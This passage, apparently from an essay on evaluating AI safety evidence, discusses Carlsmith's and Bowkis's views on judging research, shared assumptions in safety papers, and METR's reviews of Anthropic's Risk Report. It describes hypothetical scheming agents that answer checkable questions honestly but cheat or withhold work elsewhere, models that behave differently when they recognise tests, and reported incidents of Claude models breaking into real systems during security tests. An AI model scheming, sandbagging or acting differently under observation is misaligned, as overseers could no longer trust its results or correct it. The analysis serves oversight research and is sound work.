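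Both of Anthropic's studies are closer to improving a score than to normal science, so they are weak evidence about the harder cases. Even these studies depended on a judgement about what to measure. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed it by 2.0%. An overseer who had seen only the first result would have had good reason to believe the method worked. The other benchmarks exposed the error, but no benchmark exists for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet.

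Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want ways to evaluate conceptual arguments, and both think empirical results are easier to check. They disagree about how much a decision to deploy a powerful system can rest on those results. An overseer can thoroughly check the claim that a method reduces deception in a particular model on particular tests. Concluding that the next model will be safe also requires an argument connecting those tests to that model, which more tests of the same kind don't supply.

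### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith describes two ways to evaluate research, whether it was done by people or by AI. One is to judge the output by examining the report, its data and its code. The other is to judge the process that produced it, such as by finding out how reliable the researcher is. A hospital, for example, doesn't repeat every blood test, because it knows how often the laboratory makes mistakes. Most evaluation combines both methods.

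When an overseer can't check an output directly, the main alternative is to judge the process that produced it. For example, the overseer might give an agent 100 questions with known answers and find that it gets 95 right. If the real question is similar, that score is useful evidence that the agent's answer is correct, even though nobody can verify it. Carlsmith thinks studying agents' behaviour in this way can be extremely powerful, provided they aren't scheming, meaning secretly working towards goals of their own. A scheming agent could do honest work on questions with known answers and cheat on the rest, or withhold good research it was able to do.

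Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if agents are honest, nobody can confirm that skill on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones without evaluating answers to the uncheckable ones. An agent may predict the results of existing honesty tests very well and still be poor at designing a test that reveals dishonesty. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, practice on them won't help.

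They suggest two partial solutions, and an overseer could adapt both. One is to use finished research projects whose results came out after the agent's training data ends. The agent has to decide what to do next or what an experiment implies, and the overseer already knows how things turned out. The other is to use questions that are hard for most people but easy for a specialist. Non-specialists judge the agent's work, with whatever help the overseer wants to test, and the specialist marks their judgements. Like fake-data simulation, both methods compare results against a known answer, but they test judgement instead of a statistical program. Neither method can include questions that no specialist can answer, which may matter most for systems more capable than people.

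### Adding up evidence that shares an assumption

An overall safety assessment usually combines many findings. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together they look convincing, but if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

For example, suppose the overseer starts with a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and that a favourable paper is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it isn't. The starting odds of scheming are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each favourable paper halves them if the papers are independent.

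Now suppose that all the papers rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model would produce favourable papers just as often as a safe one. Then n favourable papers multiply the odds by

0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ + 0.1

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
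| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 2.4% |

Treating ten papers as independent makes the risk look about 100 times smaller than it is. Beyond ten, more papers hardly help, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from the assumption they share. The overseer would learn more from one experiment that tests this assumption than from 90 more papers that rely on it. Checking the ten papers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each may be correct if the assumption holds.

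This resembles the problem of two reviewers who miss the same errors, but a reviewer's misses are easier to measure, with planted errors. Nobody can plant a false theory of how AI systems behave and count how many researchers fail to notice it. An overseer can instead list the assumptions behind each finding, set aside every finding that needs a particular assumption, and check whether the remaining findings still support the conclusion. In the August study, for example, setting aside everything that relies on an AI judge from Anthropic would exclude the Petri audits but leave the benchmarks scored by a fixed rule.

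The list will be incomplete. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents may share flaws through their training data, that human reviewers share biases too, and that a large volume of research makes the connections harder to trace. A change in the system can also create a new connection. If a new model learned to recognise when people were testing it, findings from otherwise unrelated tests could all fail at once.

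### Where the template stops

A computer could simulate the reference distribution for the 200 sycophancy answers, and the overseer could estimate the one for a new training run from other runs. There is no comparable way to find out how a future AI system will behave in situations where nobody has tested it.

Past behaviour is limited evidence of alignment. If a model shows no serious misbehaviour in 1,000 random test conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious misbehaviour is about 0.3%. That limit applies only to conversations like those in the test. A model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in real use, in which case the test results are a poor guide to its behaviour there.

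The next model is harder still. Suppose that none of a developer's ten earlier models turned out to be severely misaligned. If the next one were a random draw from the same population, the upper limit on the chance that it is misaligned would be

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Even this weak limit assumes that the new model is a random draw, which is probably false because developers build each model to be more capable than the last. They can argue that it will resemble its predecessors because they trained it similarly, but the overseer has to judge that as a causal argument, which a p-value can't settle.

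Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this type, with a chain of eight main claims meant to show that misalignment poses a low risk. One claim is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, which is supported partly by experience with earlier Anthropic models. The report's listed limitations include that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. The second limitation could weaken several supporting claims at once, because both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new ones depend largely on how models behave when observed.

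### An outside review of a safety argument

The *Risk Report* includes a review of its risk assessment, written by Claude, a model from the family being assessed. Anthropic also sought a more independent opinion from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument as a whole. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July.

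They disagreed about the reason, attributing the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In statistical terms, the tests had little severity, because a dangerous model might also have passed them.

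How long a conclusion of "low risk" holds depends on the reason for it. A conclusion based on good alignment training might still hold for the next model if Anthropic trains it the same way, but one based on limited capabilities stops holding once a model becomes capable enough. A reader who looked only at the verdict would not know about this limit, and checking the individual numbers in the *Risk Report* would not have revealed it.

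Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version was still more informative than the public one, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but a veto creates a selection problem like that of an agent that reports only its best result, because the published reviews may not be typical of all the reviews that outsiders wrote.

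METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. It had much more access to non-public data, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

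Outside criticism can also change the argument under review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated those changes, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see the criticism as it stood before Anthropic responded.

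Even preparing for an outside review can expose a fault. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests because a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling files for METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, which a more careful reading of the original transcripts would not have found. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.
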